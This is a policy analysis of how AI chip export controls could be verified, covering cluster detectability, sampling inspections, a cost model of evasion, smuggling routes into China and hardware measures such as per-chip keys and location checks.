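The largest AI projects are hard to hide. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper by Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), defines large-scale use as thousands of AI chips running for several months. An H100 can draw 700 watts, so 10,000 of them need about 7 megawatts before cooling, roughly the average demand of 6,000 American homes. A regulator could visit the data centres that hold most AI chips, whereas Sony could not visit every home with a PlayStation.

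A developer could split a large training run between smaller sites. Scher and Thiergart give the example of several groups of about 5,000 chips working together, and conclude that governments might have to monitor fairly small data centres. They would rather track chips from the factory onwards than search for secret data centres, which may be difficult to find.

CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* expects China to concentrate its chips in clusters of 100,000 or more and to conceal its strengths and weaknesses. Satellites might reveal such a site, but American inspectors could not enter it without Chinese permission. The size of AI projects therefore helps more under an agreement that gives inspectors access than when one country is trying to enforce its export rules against another.

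### Finding some of the diversion

While a film studio has to prevent almost every leak, an export regulator can achieve a lot by finding a few missing chips, because each one can lead investigators to the company that diverted it.

The arithmetic that works against the studio works in the regulator's favour. Suppose a front company declares 2,000 chips in Malaysia and has secretly sent 5% of them to China. If an inspector picks 60 of the declared chips at random and asks to see them, the chance of finding at least one missing is about

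1 − 0.95⁶⁰ = 95%.

Some smuggling rings are so large that catching one would matter even if many small ones escaped. Epoch AI's *Chip smuggling* describes a case in which US prosecutors accused employees of Supermicro, an American server maker, of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia chips through another company to China. At $30,000 a chip, that would be about 80,000 chips, or fewer if the total includes the price of the servers that held them.

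The effect of a partial success depends on how much China relies on smuggled chips. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025) cites an estimate by the researcher Erich Grunewald that such chips make up 10% to 50% of China's capacity for training AI models. Halving the number of smuggled chips would reduce that capacity by 5% to 25%.

### A state as the attacker

A government can afford to ruin far more hardware than a hobbyist, who loses a few hundred dollars with each console. It could spend $3 million on 100 AI chips, ruin most of them while looking for a weakness, and consider the money well spent. It could also keep trying for years. Published research has found that current trusted execution environments (TEEs) are weak against attackers with physical access, and Scher and Thiergart warn that existing AI chips may not be secure enough against well-resourced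 states.

An attacker doesn't have to start with the chip. Rohlf expects a state to try to steal the source code from the company that writes it, and to target the engineers' own computers. This is a realistic concern, because Lapsus$, a group that included teenagers, got into Nvidia's network in 2022. A chip's physical defences would help little if someone stole the keys used to approve its firmware.

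State-backed buyers may also be able to obtain more chips than any group of hobbyists could. According to CSIS, Huawei allegedly used front companies to get more than 2 million chips from TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips.

However, many of those a control has to stop are not governments. A reseller in Malaysia who wants a quick profit has no laboratory and may give up if the job becomes expensive. A control could be useful against this reseller even if a determined state could defeat it, unless the state or a criminal group shared its method.

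### When does evasion pay?

Rohlf argues that a control must be extremely costly to defeat, and that an attacker's total cost should at least grow in proportion to the number of chips. A simple model shows why this matters. Suppose an attacker spends a one-off sum F to develop a method, then spends c on each chip and gains V from each. With N chips, evasion pays when

F + cN < VN.

If c is less than V, evasion pays once N is greater than F ÷ (V − c). If c is at least V, it never pays, however many chips the attacker has.

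This example assumes that F is $10 million and V is $30,000. These figures illustrate the model and are not estimates of what an attack would cost. V is based on the price of a chip, which is a rough stand-in for the gain. Epoch AI's *Topic Overview* (2026) says AI chips cost tens of thousands of dollars each.

| Type of defeat | Cost per chip (c) | Result with 100 chips | Result with 10,000 chips | Break-even point |
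|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class break | $100 | Loses $7 million | Gains $289 million | About 335 chips |
| Cheaper per-chip defeat | $20,000 | Loses $9 million | Gains $90 million | 1,000 chips |
| Costlier per-chip defeat | $40,000 | Loses $11 million | Loses $110 million | None |

None of the methods is profitable for an attacker with only 100 chips. For an attacker with 10,000, enough for a large training run, the class break is hugely profitable. The $20,000 method is also profitable, even though its cost grows with every chip. To deter this attacker, the cost must therefore grow in proportion to the number of chips and also exceed the gain per chip.

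Making the first attack harder would help designers less. If F rose tenfold to $100 million, a class break would still pay for anyone with about 3,350 chips.

Small buyers can also share the initial cost. A hundred companies with 100 chips each would all lose money if they developed the class break separately. If one seller developed it and supplied them all, N would be 10,000. Cheat shops already spread the cost of each cheat over many subscribers.

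The model is least reliable for governments, because a chip may be worth far more to them than its price. If a state valued each chip at $100,000, even the $40,000 method would pay for itself once the state had 167 chips. The state might also accept a loss if it badly wanted the computing power. Its cost per chip would probably fall as its engineers gained practice.

Even a check that smugglers can sometimes evade adds to their costs. If it gave investigators a one-in-five chance of seizing a $30,000 chip, it would add an average of $6,000 to the cost of diverting each one. That could deter a reseller with a small profit margin, but probably not a state.

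### Old chips, rival chips and rented chips

V is the gain over the attacker's next-best option. If a company can get similar computing power without controlled chips, it has less reason to defeat the control, but the control also achieves less. The other routes have their own limits and drawbacks, so a control can still give some protection when some powerful chips lack it. Rohlf goes too far in arguing that it gives none unless every sufficiently powerful chip has it, on the grounds that an adversary will choose the easiest route.

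Chips sold before a control exists are one such route, but they should become less important with time. Emberson estimates in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that total capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. At that rate, the chips in use when a control first shipped would supply about 9% of the total after two years and less than 1% after four. If growth slowed to 2.5-fold a year, the shares would be 16% and just under 3%.

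A shrinking share of the world's capacity can still be enough for a dangerous project. A cluster of 10,000 H100s that can train a given model today will still be able to train it in 2032 if the chips work. Better training methods may let the same cluster train a more capable model.

Manufacturers and governments could add some controls to existing chips. The engineer James Petrie told AI Frontiers that Nvidia would need only a firmware update to make its chips answer location checks. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could design and test one version of flexHEG in less than two years and then fit it to chips already in use. Baker and colleagues are more cautious about relying on security features inside existing chips, and say that insecure chips may need replacing. All of these changes require access to the chip, which an operator who wants more American chips might grant but someone holding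 smuggled ones would not.

China is also developing its own chips, whether or not American ones contain controls. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026) found that permission to sell the H200 to China did not seem to be changing the country's push to build its own AI industry. Andrew Lohn told a US congressional commission that Beijing had apparently promoted domestic suppliers even when that meant shortages (*Andrew Lohn Testimony*, 2026). American controls could strengthen that push, but dropping them would not end it.

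A company can use chips without smuggling them by renting them. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) reported in May that Alibaba and ByteDance were training their latest language models on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia. In December 2025 Tencent agreed to pay a Japanese cloud company $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips. At least eleven state-linked Chinese organisations had sought restricted technology through cloud services in other countries. American law allowed these rentals at the time, and every chip was where its owner said it was.

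The US rule of November 2026 tries to close this gap. It puts much more scrutiny on sales to third-party data centres abroad (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). NVIDIA says it is applying the new remote-access rules worldwide and supports a law that would explicitly authorise them. That suggests their legal basis may be open to challenge.

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, distinguishes three things a regulator may need to verify: where a chip is, who has it and what they do with it. A reported case shows why it matters who has the chip. According to Bloomberg reporting cited by AI Frontiers, smugglers sent more than 8,000 AI chips, worth $300 million, to Russia through an Indian pharmaceutical company in six months. Location checks could have revealed that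 the chips had left India. Checking why a pharmaceutical company needed so many chips might have stopped the sale.

### CSET's simulation

CSET compared the costs of ping-based location verification and physical inspections, the only two methods that met its four criteria. Tavenner reports that the researchers simulated more than 10 million scenarios. For each one, they modelled each method's cost and how many diverted chips it would be expected to find.

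In every scenario, inspections found no more diverted chips per dollar than remote checks by servers, so the ranking doesn't depend on one set of assumptions. Inspections probably do no better because inspectors have to travel to each site, while a network of servers can check thousands of chips repeatedly at little extra cost.

The result concerns the cost of detection, not how much smuggling either method would deter, which Feldgoise considers unknowable. Simulating millions of scenarios can't remove that uncertainty, because a simulation varies only what its designers put into it, and nobody has yet seen how smugglers respond to a compulsory check. Feldgoise also said that ping-based verification has serious limitations that make it less useful.

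CSET's *Export Controls* concludes that the most effective approach would probably combine ping-based location checks with a small number of inspections. The two methods can fail in different ways. *AI Chip Smuggling*, from the British security think tank BISI, notes that smugglers can pass an inspection by showing non-working replicas while the real servers go elsewhere. A replica can't sign a reply to a location check unless it has a genuine chip's key. If a chip stops answering, an inspector can find out why.

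### How chips reach China

Real cases give a better idea of which smuggling a location check would catch. C4ADS, a Washington non-profit that investigates illicit trade, traced three smuggling routes using Chinese government records, Southeast Asian trade data and company records. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026) reports the findings in the table's second column. The third column is inferred from how location checks work.

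| Route | Evidence | What a location check could show |
|---|---|---|
| Purchases by Chinese universities and research institutions | At least 56 restricted Nvidia chips, worth $1.7 million, from July 2025 to January 2026 | That chips were missing from the site their first buyer declared |
| Shipments through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China | 50 shipments, worth about $13.4 million, from 2023 to 2025 | That chips had left the country where they were registered |
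| Companies with unclear owners | Megaspeed, which imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware from 2022 to 2025 | Which chips had moved, but not who controlled the rest |

The universities and institutes often bought chips as part of much larger contracts, from companies without the proper credentials. C4ADS's *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026) describes a contract that a state-owned telecommunications institute awarded to a supplier that was not an authorised Nvidia distributor. The contract was for a system with four A100s, a chip the United States has restricted since 2022.

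Four A100s, or even 56 chips, are far too few to train a leading model, so a control aimed only at the largest projects need not cover them. But a small number of chips can be useful for military research, and most of the buyers had ties to the Chinese government and the defence industry. In a separate investigation with the New York Times, C4ADS reviewed more than 100,000 procurement documents and found buyers that the United States had already blacklisted for supporting China's military modernisation.

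The first two routes together account for about $15 million, or roughly 500 chips at $30,000 each. The estimate of all smuggling in 2024 and 2025 is about 900 times as large. Kondi says the findings almost certainly understate the problem, since they include only chips that the available records name. Such records are good evidence of smugglers' methods but a poor basis for estimating how many chips are smuggled.

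Megaspeed imported about 300 times as much hardware by value as C4ADS traced through the other two routes. That doesn't mean the company diverted it all, and the ownership evidence shows only possible ties to China. Bloomberg reporting, cited by Epoch AI, suggests that Megaspeed's data centres in Malaysia hold tens of thousands fewer chips than the company imported. A location check could quickly settle whether they do.

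These routes also weaken the argument that AI chips have few, well-known owners. Nvidia and its distributors usually know the first buyer of a large order. After several resales, the chips may belong to a company that nobody in the official supply chain has heard of.

### Have designers learned from past failures?

Designers of chip controls have tried to avoid the mistakes of DRM. Giving every chip its own key avoids a repeat of HDCP's leaked master key. This raises c in the model above, because the attacker has to extract a new key for each chip. Separate keys do not help against a flaw in firmware that all the chips share, which would still be a class break.

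Experts disagree about how well a key would resist removal. Petrie told AI Frontiers that Nvidia's key is inside the chip, very small and difficult to remove. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, think an adversary with physical access might be able to extract it. They propose recognising each chip by characteristics of its hardware, so that there is no stored key to steal. Their prototype identified chips with up to 100% accuracy, but only in small tests. The method would have to work on many thousands of similar chips, as they age and run different jobs, before a regulator could rely on it.

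Machines could also keep checking that their neighbours are still there. Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* quotes an industry source saying that a smuggler would have to move the whole group together to avoid notice. The checks would make it harder to remove a few servers from a large data centre, but would do less against a front company that planned to ship its entire order to China.

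NIST is studying how radio signals could reveal that someone has tampered with a device. Horansky (2026), in *Measurement Research Could Help Devices Tell You If They've Been Tampered With*, says such a radio "fingerprint" could help protect buyers from substandard devices. But a smuggler, unlike a buyer worried about fakes, won't want to run the test, so tamper evidence is useful for chip controls only if someone independent can examine the chip.

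An enclosure that destroys the chip when someone opens it doesn't need an inspector, and it makes each attempt expensive. If half of all attempts destroyed a $30,000 chip, the attacker would lose one chip per success on average, which would add $30,000 to c. If only a fifth did, the extra cost would be $7,500. An attacker who improved with practice could therefore remove much of the deterrent.

Inspections can make up for some of what the technology can't yet do. Scher and Thiergart say inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras in data centres immediately, if governments let them in. Baker and colleagues propose combining several independent methods: security features in the chips, two kinds of monitoring device attached from outside, whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and ordinary intelligence work. If three methods each missed half of all violations, and their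 failures were unrelated, one violation in eight would escape all three.

Baker and colleagues expect the chip features and external devices to be open to circumvention until research makes substantial progress. Whistleblower programmes and interviews need little new technology, but their success depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. The failures of these technical and human methods might well be related, since a state that can tamper with chips can also intimidate the people who work with them.

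Supporters have also narrowed what they ask chips to do. Advocates quoted by AI Frontiers stress that a location check, unlike the Clipper chip, would give nobody access to private data. *The Chip Security Act*, by CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for AI safety laws, says the bill explicitly forbids kill switches. But the clause it quotes only bars reading the bill as requiring features that hinder a chip's operation, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism" (geofencing would disable a chip outside an approved area). A manufacturer could still add such features voluntarily.

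A narrow control is easier for owners and foreign governments to accept, but a chip that only reports its location will keep working after it reaches China. Then the regulator's main hope is to catch the people who sent it before they send more chips.
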